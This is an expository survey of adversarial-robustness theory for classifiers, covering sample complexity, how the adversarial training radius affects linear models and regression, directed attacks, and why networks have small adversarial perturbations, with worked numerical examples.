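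The logarithm appears because the largest of d Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, and the adversary in this proof has to erase that coordinate too. Bhagoji and colleagues close the gap between the upper and lower bounds by also counting the cases where the adversary removes only part of the guess and the noise in the new input cancels the rest.

Schmidt and colleagues left l2 perturbations to future work, but the same proof works for them and is simpler. The guess has length about a‖μ‖, so an l2 adversary can erase it whenever α ≥ a‖μ‖, that is, a ≤ r. The sample requirement for robustness derived for the averaging classifier is therefore a threshold for all algorithms in high dimension. With fewer examples, no algorithm does better than chance on average over the direction of μ.

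The adversary in this proof uses one perturbation per class. This perturbation depends on the training data but not on the classifier, so it works against every algorithm trained on those data. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with transferability, the common observation that adversarial examples made for one network also fool others.

### Binary data, images and unlabelled examples

The lower bound relies on Gaussian noise. To show how much this matters, Schmidt and colleagues analyse a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed class vector with probability 1/2 + τ. One example is again enough for a low clean error when τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), and linear classifiers again need on the order of √d/log d examples to be robust at the largest radii they can withstand. A slightly non-linear classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to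 +1 or −1 needs only one example to be robust for every ε < 1, because the rounding undoes any change smaller than 1.

Rounding gives less protection against an l2 adversary, who can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few coordinates and flip them, but it still helps a good deal. Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1. A classifier knows the class vector, rounds the input and takes a majority vote. A typical input agrees with the vector in 6,000 coordinates, so the adversary has to flip 1,000 of them, which takes a perturbation of length about 32. The signal norm, which is half the distance between the class means, is only 20. On typical inputs, the classifier therefore withstands perturbations longer than the signal norm, which is impossible with Gaussian noise.

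Experiments on images, with a limit on how much each pixel can change, are consistent with this. On MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, adversarial training gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the network fitted the training images even under attack, but Schmidt and colleagues report test accuracy of about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. When they varied the number of training images, clean accuracy on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Adding a rounding layer sharply reduced the data needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

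These curves describe particular networks and a particular training method, so they don't rule out an algorithm that needs less data. Schmidt and colleagues say their lower bound could be avoided if real images contain much less noise than the model assumes, or if an algorithm has useful prior information about the signal.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that the extra examples don't need labels. They split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether predictions change under perturbation. Stability doesn't depend on the true labels, so a learner can improve it with unlabelled inputs.

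In the example with d = 18,000, 100 labelled examples produce a classifier that is right 96% of the time. Suppose that it labels 2,200 new inputs and a second classifier averages those. By the same kind of calculation as before, the second classifier has an alignment of about 0.85, and its robust error at r = 0.4 is about 1.2%, down from 60%. The wrong labels do little harm because they shorten the average signal by only 8%.

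### When more data widens the gap

For the averaging classifier, more examples raise the alignment a and so lower both the clean and the robust error. The clean error falls faster at first, so the difference between the two errors grows until a = r/2 and then shrinks. In the r = 0.4 column of the table, the robust error exceeds the clean error by 60 percentage points at n = 5, 68 at n = 30 and 56 at n = 100.

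*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies a different gap, the clean test loss of an adversarially trained classifier minus that of an ordinarily trained one. It uses Gaussian classes, an l-infinity adversary with limit ε, and the linear loss −y(w·x), with each weight capped at size W. Under this loss, training treats each coordinate separately. Ordinary training gives every weight the full size W, with the sign of that coordinate's average in the data. Adversarial training does the same when the average is larger than ε in magnitude, and otherwise sets the weight to zero, because the adversary could more than cancel the coordinate's contribution.

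If every coordinate of μ equals μ₀, a change of ε in every coordinate has a perturbation ratio of ε/μ₀. This ratio determines the effect of adding more data.

- If ε > μ₀, the gap grows with every additional example. The averages settle near μ₀, so adversarial training discards more and more coordinates that ordinary training uses.
- If ε < μ₀, the gap grows at first and later shrinks to zero. The growth lasts longer when the noise is stronger or when ε is closer to μ₀. At σ = 2μ₀, the theorem guarantees growth for n below 6 when ε is half of μ₀, and for n below about 24 when ε is 95% of it.

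In a follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), Min, Chen and Karbasi drop the comparison and study the clean loss of the adversarially trained classifier alone. When ε is small relative to the signal, more data always lowers this loss. When ε is just below μ₀, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again, and the rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ₀. When ε is at least μ₀, the loss keeps rising once n is large enough. In their one-dimensional simulation with σ = 2μ₀, more data still lowered the loss when ε was half of μ₀.

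The linear loss exaggerates the effect somewhat because it depends on the size of the weights, whereas the number of mistakes depends only on their direction. But Min and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified two-dimensional model, more data always increases ordinary misclassification error when the training perturbations are large. At ε ≥ μ₀ the adversary can erase the signal in the Gaussian model, so no classifier could be robust there, and adversarial training reduces clean accuracy without improving robustness.

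### Rates without the Gaussian assumption

In the Gaussian model, a learner has to find only one direction. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assume much less. Their inputs lie in the unit cube, with a density bounded above and away from zero, and the boundary between the classes may curve. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the label +1. Two numbers describe the difficulty of the problem:

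- The smoothness s measures how gradually η changes. For s ≤ 1, moving a small distance h changes η by at most a constant times h^s, and larger values of s require derivatives.
- The margin exponent γ limits the number of ambiguous inputs. The probability that η(x) lies within t of one half is at most a constant times t^γ.

Zhang and colleagues compare a classifier's robust error with the lowest possible clean error. For the best learning rule on the hardest distribution in this class, the excess is, up to constants,

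n^(−s(1+γ)/(2s+d)) + ψ(α)

where ψ(α) is α^(s(1+γ)/(s+1)) when sγ < 1, and α when sγ > 1. At sγ = 1 it is also α, with an extra logarithmic factor if s > 1.

The term with n is the error from learning from a finite sample, and it is the same as without an adversary. The attack adds the term with α, which does not contain n and so, as in the Gaussian model, remains even for a learner who knows the distribution exactly.

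The favourable dependence on dimension does not carry over from the Gaussian model. In that model, once n is large, doubling n halves the excess error at any d. Here the exponent of n depends on d. With s = γ = 1 and d = 10, the learning term is n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many examples. A million examples bring it to 0.1, ignoring constants. More data would still help noticeably at radii well below 0.1, but at radii well above it the attack accounts for most of the excess error.

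The proof of the attack term uses a narrow region, of width h, where the more probable label differs from the label around it. A classifier can ignore the region, which raises clean error by about h^(s+1), or keep it and its boundary, which exposes inputs with a total probability of about α to attack. Ignoring the region adds less error when h is below about α^(1/(s+1)), so a robust classifier should smooth away details finer than that. If η is rougher in some directions than in others, the power of α depends only on the roughest direction, while the learning term depends on an average over all directions.

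This smoothing reduces clean accuracy. When s ≤ 1 and sγ < 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that over a range of radii, no classifier achieves both the best clean rate and the best robust rate. In one dimension with s = 1, γ = 1/2 and α = n^(−1/2), the best robust excess is of order n^(−3/8), but a classifier that keeps the best clean rate can do no better than order n^(−1/3). The ratio of these rates is n^(1/24), which is still less than 2 at a million examples.

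## What the training radius does to a linear classifier

Adversarial training accounts for an adversary, which the averaging classifier does not. For a linear classifier and an l2 attack, the training radius often has no effect on the classifier that training eventually reaches, so a larger radius often doesn't make that classifier more robust. Below, α_train is the training radius and α is still the radius at test.

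### The inner search in closed form

For a linear classifier, the worst l2 perturbation is already known, so no search is needed. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that for any loss that falls as y(w·x) rises, the highest loss in the ball is the ordinary loss evaluated at

y(w·x) − α_train‖w‖

This turns adversarial training into a single minimisation over the weights. If the ordinary loss is convex, the robust loss is convex too, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The only new difficulty is a kink at w = 0, where ‖w‖ has no gradient. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent leaves the kink at its first step and stays away from it.

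### Why the direction stays the same

Training data are linearly separable if some linear classifier labels every training input correctly. The smallest margin of such a classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training input. The maximum-margin classifier maximizes this distance, and the maximum, γ, is the training margin.

An l2 attack subtracts α_train from every margin of every linear classifier, so it doesn't change which classifier maximizes the smallest margin. In an example from Li and colleagues, the +1 class contains the training points (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1), and the −1 class contains (−0.5, −1) and (−0.75, −1). The best weights point along (0, 1) and give all four points a margin of 1. Training at a radius of 0.95 reduces these margins to 0.05, but it also reduces the smallest margin of every other direction by 0.95, so (0, 1) remains the best.

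Li and colleagues prove that the outcome of training depends on whether the radius exceeds γ.

- If α_train < γ, the robust loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which is also where ordinary gradient descent ends up.
- If α_train > γ, no linear classifier withstands the attack on every training input. The robust loss then has a unique finite minimum, which is also the minimum of the ordinary loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖.

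For the exponential loss that they analyse, comparing the two gradients shows that λ equals α_train times the ordinary loss at the solution.

Since only the direction of the weights affects the predicted labels, ordinary training and adversarial training at any radius below γ approach the same classifier, with the same clean error and the same robust error at every test radius. This result is specific to l2. When the attack is instead limited on each coordinate, it reduces the margin more for some weight directions than for others, so the direction that training approaches depends on the radius.

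### How fast training gets there

The radius does matter when training stops after a finite number of steps, as real training does. Li and colleagues split the weight vector into a part along the maximum-margin direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part stays bounded, so the error in direction shrinks only as fast as the weights grow. After t steps, the weight vector's length is at least roughly log t/(γ − α_train). By this estimate, training with a radius of 90% of the margin makes the weights grow ten times as fast as ordinary training.

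At a fixed radius this is only a constant factor. To get a faster rate, Li and colleagues set the radius closer to γ the longer they plan to train. Reaching a directional error of ε then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, whereas the bound for ordinary training grows as exp(1/ε). At ε = 0.1 these expressions are 100 and about 22,000. The comparison ignores constants and a less favourable dependence on the number of examples. The method also requires knowing γ in advance.

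Charles and colleagues get a similar speed-up from a simpler algorithm, the perceptron, which updates its weights only on examples it gets wrong. In their version, an example counts as wrong if its margin is at most α_train, and the update adds the attacked example to the weights. The argument for the speed-up is short when no input is longer than 1.

1. Each update moves the weights by at least γ − α_train along the maximum-margin direction, so after T updates their length is at least T(γ − α_train).
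2. Each update increases the squared length by at most (1 + α_train)², so the length is at most √T(1 + α_train).
3. Both can hold only if T ≤ ((1 + α_train)/(γ − α_train))².

After that many updates, every training margin is at least α_train. For γ = 0.5, the bound is 25 updates at a radius of 0.25 and 841 at a radius of 0.45.

This result depends on the gradient-like update. Charles and colleagues also consider a rule that may choose any classifier that separates the training data and all earlier adversarial examples. In the worst case, the chosen classifier's margin stays small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension.

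For comparison, they claim that ordinary gradient descent with one training point, (1, 0), and starting weights (0, c) takes at least exp(c/(1 − m)) steps to reach margin m. This overstates the number of steps needed. With c = 1, the first weight only has to grow to m/√(1 − m²), and following the updates directly gives about 9 steps for m = 0.9, 1,100 for m = 0.99 and 5 billion for m = 0.999. The number of steps still grows exponentially, but this becomes a practical problem only very close to the maximum margin.

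These early results required small steps, and for per-coordinate attacks Li and colleagues needed steps exponentially small in √d. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) prove convergence to the robust maximum-margin direction for any constant step size. The error in direction falls as ln ln t/ln t, and an example shows that this rate is the best possible in general. Ignoring constants, this expression equals 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice give the proof for per-coordinate attacks and say that it extends to l2, where the robust direction is the ordinary maximum-margin one. Because convergence is so slow, two linear classifiers trained at different radii can still differ noticeably after any realistic amount of training.

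### A training margin larger than the signal

In the signal-plus-noise model, the training margin can be far larger than the signal norm. The following estimate is a calculation from the model, not a published theorem.

1. Let zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ be the noisy copy of μ that training input i provides. The training margin is the distance from the origin to the nearest weighted average of the zᵢ, and the maximum-margin weights point towards that average.
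2. When d is much larger than n, the n noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and all have length close to σ√d. A weighted average with weights pᵢ then has a squared length of about ‖μ‖² + dσ²Σpᵢ².
3. The sum Σpᵢ² is smallest when every weight is 1/n, so

γ ≈ √(‖μ‖² + dσ²/n)

The weighted average nearest the origin is almost the plain average, so the maximum-margin classifier is almost the averaging classifier and has the same alignment. Because the plain average is itself one of the weighted averages, its length is an upper limit on γ for every n and d. When n is comparable to d, γ is noticeably smaller than this limit.

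In the earlier example with d = 18,000, n = 100, ‖μ‖ = 5 and σ = 1, the training margin is √(25 + 180), or about 14.3. Adversarial training at a radius of 10 can therefore produce a classifier that labels every training input correctly under any perturbation within that radius. No classifier can beat chance on new inputs at a radius of 10, which is twice the signal norm, and the trained classifier fails on practically all of them.

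The gap comes from the noise in the training inputs. The weights contain a share of each training input's noise, which contributes 12.6 of the 14.3 units of that input's margin, and the signal contributes the other 1.7. A new input's noise is unrelated to the weights, so its margin averages 1.7, with a standard deviation of 1. Training at a radius of 10 doesn't change the direction of the weights, so the clean error stays at 4%.

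The average margin on new inputs is a‖μ‖, which is also the test radius at which the classifier's accuracy drops to chance. The product of this margin and the training margin is ‖μ‖², so for a fixed ‖μ‖, one shrinks as the other grows. The table keeps d = 18,000 and varies the number of examples.

| Examples n | Training margin | Average margin on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 25 | 1.0 |
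| 100 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 3.8 |

More data lowers the training margin and raises the margin on new inputs, and both approach the signal norm of 5. In high dimension, a large robust margin on the training set is therefore a sign of too few examples and doesn't show that the classifier is robust.

### Training radii above the margin

Once α_train exceeds γ, the direction of the weights starts to change. A short argument shows where it goes. Let v be the average of the zᵢ, which is the weight vector of the averaging classifier. For a convex loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin. Training reaches a lower loss than zero weights would give, so the average score after the attack must be positive:

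w·v − α_train‖w‖ > 0

The cosine of the angle between w and v is therefore greater than α_train/‖v‖. As α_train rises towards ‖v‖, the trained classifier must approach the averaging classifier. When α_train reaches ‖v‖, no weights do better than the zero vector, so training returns no classifier.

No learning rule beats the averaging classifier here without prior information about μ, so the best training radius is just below ‖v‖, which is about √(‖μ‖² + dσ²/n). This radius is larger than the signal norm, and so larger than any test radius at which robustness is possible.

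The effect of the choice depends on d/n. With 18,000 dimensions and 100 examples, γ and ‖v‖ differ by less than 1%, and so do the alignments of the two classifiers. When d and n are both large and equal, with ‖μ‖ = 5 and σ = 1, standard high-dimensional equations for the maximum-margin classifier give a margin of 3.95 and an alignment of 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the averaging classifier. At a test radius of 2, raising the training radius from below 3.95 to just under 5.1 would lower the robust error from 0.6% to 0.2%.

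Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification*, analyse what happens when d and n grow together at a fixed ratio. In this limit, random fluctuations average out and the robust error converges to a fixed value. Computing it requires solving for a few unknowns, including the length of the trained weights along the signal and their length perpendicular to it. Their analysis allows the noise to be larger in some directions than in others. They say that concurrent work by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi reaches similar results for a narrower set of noise distributions.

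Taheri and colleagues note that, for l2 attacks and equal noise in every direction, the robust error depends on the trained weights only through the ratio of those two lengths, which also measures alignment. The training radius that gives the best alignment is therefore best for every test radius, including zero. The common practice of training at the test radius has no justification in this model.

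With unlimited data, training at any radius between zero and the signal norm provably gives the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve. The radius matters most at intermediate sample sizes, where there is enough data for the direction to vary but not enough to determine μ.

The curves in the main paper are for per-coordinate attacks. Simulations in 200 dimensions, averaged over 20 runs, agree closely with the predictions. Three patterns stand out.

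- With very few examples per dimension, clean error is the same for every training radius. With more, adversarial training lowers clean error, and with many more it raises it.
- The training radius with the lowest robust error is usually larger than the test radius, and it falls as the number of examples grows. Taheri and colleagues saw the same on MNIST.
- Both errors fall steadily as data are added, with a second sharp drop just after the training set becomes too large to separate robustly.

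The l2 calculation reproduces the effect of scarce data and the size of the best radius, but not the harm to clean error when data are plentiful. Under a per-coordinate limit, the best robust classifier gives less weight to small coordinates of μ than the best clean classifier does. With l2 and equal noise, the two classifiers have the same direction.

### Regression and the minimum-norm solution

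In regression the target y is a number, and the model predicts w·x. An l2 attack can always push the prediction further from the target by α_train‖w‖. If e is the error before the attack, the robust squared loss is

(|e| + α_train‖w‖)² = e² + 2α_train‖w‖|e| + α_train²‖w‖²

The last term is the ridge regression penalty, a multiple of ‖w‖² added to the squared error. Ridge regression has no equivalent of the middle term, which changes the solution when the model has more weights than training examples.

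Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly, and the shortest of them is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression approaches it only as the penalty shrinks to zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) proves that adversarial training returns exactly this solution at every radius below some threshold. This happens because the middle term has a kink at e = 0, so a small error raises the loss in proportion to its size. Slightly shorter weights lower the loss too little to offset this increase until the radius is large enough.

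The threshold follows from setting the slope of the robust loss to zero at the interpolator. Write the interpolator as a weighted sum of the training inputs, w = Σcᵢxᵢ. The threshold is then

‖w‖/(n · max|cᵢ|)

For targets of +1 and −1 in the example with d = 18,000 and n = 100, this again gives about 14.3. In high dimension, the minimum-norm interpolator and the maximum-margin classifier have almost the same direction, and adversarial training stops returning each of them at about the same radius.

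A follow-up, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), points out that the radius can be set without knowing the variance of the noise in the targets. This is a practical advantage over some standard methods, where the best penalty depends on that variance.

The minimum-norm interpolator can still be extremely fragile. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study it under benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy training targets exactly and still predicts new ones almost as well as possible. They measure risk as the model's squared distance from the true regression function on new inputs, with or without an l2 attack. As n grows, the risk goes to zero without an attack but to infinity under an attack of any fixed radius, even though the true function is robust.

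The length of the weights causes both results. A fixed attack raises the risk by at least α²‖w‖², and the interpolator needs long weights to fit the noise. It fits most of the noise with many weak input directions that hardly affect ordinary predictions, but an adversary can push along those directions as easily as along any other. In one of the paper's examples, the noise variance is n^(−1/4) and the squared length of the weights grows at least in proportion to n^(1/4). Increasing the number of training examples from 10,000 to 100 million therefore multiplies this part of the adversarial risk by at least about ten. Without noise in the targets, the interpolator is never longer than the true weights, and the problem disappears.

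So adversarial training at a small radius can return a model with unbounded adversarial risk. The two results are compatible because the threshold depends on n. In Hao and Zhang's example, a rough calculation shows that the threshold falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4), so adversarial training at any fixed radius stops returning the interpolator once n is large enough.

A ridge penalty shortens the weights, but Hao and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, whatever the penalty, either the adversarial risk diverges or the ordinary risk falls more slowly than the interpolator's. The conditions require the variances of the input directions and the corresponding true weights to decrease slowly. If either decreases quickly, dropping the weak directions gives both low ordinary risk and robustness. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with a theorem by Chen, Cao and Gu, in which adversarially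 trained linear classifiers overfit benignly when the noise is low.

Sabelli describes how adversarial regression behaves during training, for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. In high dimension, the robust loss follows a predictable curve. Up to constant factors, it is the curve of ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an l2 penalty that both change during training. The reason is visible in the average robust loss. If the inputs are Gaussian and s is the root-mean-square error, the average of |e| is about 0.8s. The gradient of the average loss then has two parts:

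- the ordinary gradient of the squared error, multiplied by 1 + 0.8α_train‖w‖/s;
- the gradient of a ridge penalty with strength α_train² + 0.8α_train s/‖w‖.

The direction of training depends on the strength of the penalty divided by the multiplier. At α_train = 0.5, this ratio is 0.46 when s equals ‖w‖ and 0.06 when s is a tenth of ‖w‖. The attack therefore acts like a ridge penalty that weakens as the fit improves. Sabelli shows that if training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression with the penalty reached at that point. He also finds that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights, although one does for ordinary least squares without noise.

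In a linear model, adding parameters also means adding input dimensions. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates the two by using a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. Only the second layer is trained, so the number of parameters can grow while the input dimension stays the same. The true function is linear with a weight vector of length 1, and there are three training examples per input dimension.

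Without an attack, the largest models have the lowest error. With an l2 attack of radius 1 or more, the adversarially trained model does worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero. A radius of 1 is comparable to the signal, because a step of that length along the true weights changes the true target by as much as the target typically varies. At smaller radii the best model has a finite size, and in some settings with plenty of data it has fewer parameters than there are training examples.

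### Attacks aimed along the signal

An l2 attack reduces all margins equally, so it doesn't change the maximum-margin direction. An attack that can move inputs only along the signal can change it. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) shows that training against such an attack can increase robust error against the same attack.

In their model, the first coordinate contains the signal without noise, and the other d − 1 coordinates contain only Gaussian noise. The adversary can change the first coordinate by up to α, where α < ‖μ‖, so it can weaken the signal but not reverse it.

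Training against this attack is equivalent to shortening the signal in the training data from ‖μ‖ to ‖μ‖ − α_train while leaving the noise unchanged. With fewer examples than dimensions, the noise alone is enough to separate the training set, with a margin of about σ√(d/n). The maximum-margin classifier uses signal and noise in proportion to the margin that each provides, so its alignment is

a ≈ (‖μ‖ − α_train)/√((‖μ‖ − α_train)² + dσ²/n)

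A larger training radius makes the signal look less useful, and the classifier relies more on noise that is useless for new inputs. Clarysse and colleagues prove that the robust error rises strictly with the training radius. With the same approximation for the noise margin, their formula becomes

robust error ≈ Φ(−(‖μ‖ − α_train)(‖μ‖ − α)/(σ²√(d/n)))

Their simulations include a case with d = 1,000, n = 50 and class means 12 apart, so ‖μ‖ = 6. If σ = 1 and the test radius is 4.5, the formula gives these values:

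| Training | Alignment | Clean error | Robust error at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | below one in a trillion | 2.2% |
| Against the directed attack, radius 4.5 | 0.32 | 2.2% | 31% |

Training against the full l2 ball of radius 4.5 would do better here, although the ball contains every directed perturbation and many others. The training margin is about 7.5, so l2 training would leave the alignment at 0.80 and the robust error against the directed attack at 2.2%. Clarysse and colleagues suggest that with few examples, it may be better to avoid training on any attack that removes much of the class information, although the usual advice is to train against the attack expected at test.

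The harm is greatest when d/n is fairly large. At still larger ratios, ordinary training also fails to learn the signal, and the difference between the two methods shrinks.

To look for the same effect in images, Clarysse and colleagues pasted cut-out photographs of land birds and water birds onto random backgrounds. One attack brightened or darkened only the bird, and another blurred it as if it were moving. Both attacks reduce the information about the class without changing the background. The networks had already been trained on a large image collection, so ordinary training gave a clean error below 10% even with the smallest training sets.

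With 20 training images, robust error rose with the training radius under both attacks. Adversarial training made the network's answers slightly more stable, but it increased clean error by more than the gain in stability. With 50 images, adversarial training against motion blur reduced robust error. Stopping training early did not remove the harm at small sample sizes.

When they replaced the directed attacks with ordinary l2 or per-pixel perturbations, adversarial training reduced the networks' robust error even with few images. The linear theory predicts no lasting effect from an l2 training radius below the margin, so it doesn't explain this improvement.

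## Why ordinarily trained networks fail at small radii

Ordinary training brings a linear classifier to the maximum-margin direction, as does l2 adversarial training at small radii. Ordinarily trained neural networks, however, often fail at radii much smaller than half the distance between the class centres, even on data where a more robust network exists. Papers on these failures usually measure the radius relative to the input norm, and many find failures at radii of about ‖x‖/√d.

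### What ‖x‖/√d measures

This scale comes from the difference between random and adversarial perturbations. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* shows that random noise must be about √d times as long as an adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's label, because the noise spreads over all d directions.

In the signal-plus-noise model, the input norm is about σ√d in high dimension, so a radius of ‖x‖/√d is about σ, the noise level in a single coordinate. When d = 1,000, ‖μ‖ = 5 and σ = 1, this radius is 1.01, which is 20% of the signal norm and 10% of the distance between the class centres, 2‖μ‖. (A radius expressed as a fraction of that distance is half the perturbation ratio r, and no classifier in this model can beat chance when the fraction is 50% or more.) A perfectly aligned linear classifier has a robust error of only about 0.003% at a radius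 of 1.01, so failure there needs an explanation.

Another measure of perturbation size is the mean square distortion, α²/d. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises theorems in which adversaries succeed with a distortion that approaches zero as the dimension grows. But if the signal norm is fixed, the distortion needed to remove the whole signal also approaches zero.

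### Errors are close to most points on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small error rate is enough to put an error near almost every input. Their data lie on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. By their argument, if a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, almost every point on that sphere is close to a mislabeled one.

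1. Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√d.
2. Of all regions covering 1% of the sphere, the one furthest from the other points on average is a cap, by the isoperimetric inequality for spheres. It contains the points whose first coordinate exceeds about 2.33/√d.
3. Most points have a first coordinate near zero, so they are about 2.33/√d from the cap.

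At d = 500, this distance is 0.10. For accuracy p on the inner sphere, the distance is about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer.

Gaussian noise gives the same relation, with σ in place of 1/√d. If a classifier mislabels a fraction e of a class, at least half of that class lies within σΦ⁻¹(1 − e) of an error. A classifier therefore needs a clean error below about one in three million to be robust on most inputs at a radius of 5σ.

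Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points at d = 500. (A ReLU neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.) The network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. At an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.23 on this average distance.

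The measured distance is 60% of the 0.3 gap between the two concentric spheres. No classifier can withstand perturbations larger than half the gap, 0.15, on both spheres, so the experiment doesn't show a failure at a radius where robustness is possible. Surprisingly, though, the errors lie on the class's own sphere. By the formula, the average distance to the nearest error for a classifier with 1% error would be less than 0.15 once d exceeds about 240.

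The argument does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. It separated the spheres perfectly when trained on unlimited data. When trained on a million examples, it again made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but more than half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, and the network had adversarial examples.

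The same argument seems to explain little about MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about a fifth as far. The shape of the data therefore allows much more robustness than this network achieved.

### Theorems for classes that fill the space

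Other theorems don't assume that the classifier makes mistakes. They instead assume that each class is spread over much of the input space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, place images in the unit cube, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, where a uniform distribution has U = 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, a random image from it is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within α, with probability at least

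1 − U exp(−2πα²)/(2πα)

For U = 2 and α = 1, this exceeds 99.9%. In 3,072 dimensions, a uniformly random image has length 32, so the perturbation is about 3% of the input's length, but it is still longer than the distance between the class centres. A uniform distribution on the cube has variance 1/12 in every direction, and a density of at most 2 can at most double the mean square distance from the cube's centre in any direction. The centres of two such classes are therefore at most 0.82 apart.

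In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns Gaussian random vectors into images. Smooth means that a step of length t in the Gaussian space moves the image by at most Lt. If the classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class, more than 80% of images lie within a distance 2L of an image it labels differently. After rescaling, the typical image has length at least √(D − 1), where D is the dimension of the Gaussian space, so 2L is small compared with this length when L is much smaller than √D.

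A smooth generator cannot easily produce well-separated classes because it has to cross the gap between them quickly. For the two Gaussian classes of the signal-plus-noise model, isoperimetry gives

L ≥ σ exp(‖μ‖²/(2σ²))

At ‖μ‖ = 5σ, L is at least 268,000σ, so a perturbation of 2L would be enormous. Even at the least favourable separation, ‖μ‖ = σ, 2L is at least 1.6 times the distance between the class centres. So for two Gaussian classes, the 80% guarantee never applies at a radius where robustness is possible. Fawzi and colleagues note that their result also implies that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no smooth, high-dimensional generator can produce the distribution of natural images.

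The density condition of Shafahi and colleagues fails just as easily. In 3,072 dimensions and at α = 3, their bound becomes vacuous once U reaches about 10²⁶. A class confined to a box with sides 2% shorter than the cube's exceeds that density. The theorem no longer applies to such a class, though the class may still not be robust.

Separated classes can have a robust classifier in any dimension. For the concentric spheres, a classifier that compares ‖x‖ with 1.15 stays correct under every perturbation shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also obtains a robust classifier for the spheres from the distances between data points, without specifying this rule in advance.

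A thought experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that ‖x‖/√d is the wrong measure for images. They enlarge each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the input norm, √d and the distance between class centres by b, so ‖x‖/√d doesn't change. They prove that the radius at which every classifier fails is also multiplied by b, so it remains the same fraction of the distance between class centres.

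Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern, withstanding about twice the perturbation each time the image width doubled. Ordinarily trained networks instead became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, so their weakness came from training. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same dimension. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its classes are more spread out.

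### One gradient step in a random network

Networks with random weights have adversarial examples at an l2 distance of ‖x‖/√d, whatever the data. The reason is easiest to see in a ReLU network without bias terms, where doubling x doubles the score f(x).

1. Because the score scales with the input, it equals x·∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient with respect to the input.
2. With random weights, the direction of the gradient is almost unrelated to x. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, so |f(x)| is about ‖x‖‖∇f(x)‖/√d.
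3. If the gradient stays nearly constant, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ against the score brings it to zero. This length is about ‖x‖/√d.

The hard part of a proof is showing that the gradient stays nearly constant. In a network with one hidden layer, suppose the inputs have length √d and the weights are scaled so that each neuron receives a value of about 1. A step of length 1 then changes most of these values by only about 1/√d, so few neurons switch on or off and the gradient barely changes.

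Daniely and Shacham showed in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that gradient descent finds adversarial examples when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that a single step is enough in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). Later papers cover deeper networks (*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, 2021), other activation functions (*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, 2022) and convolutional networks (*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, 2025, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

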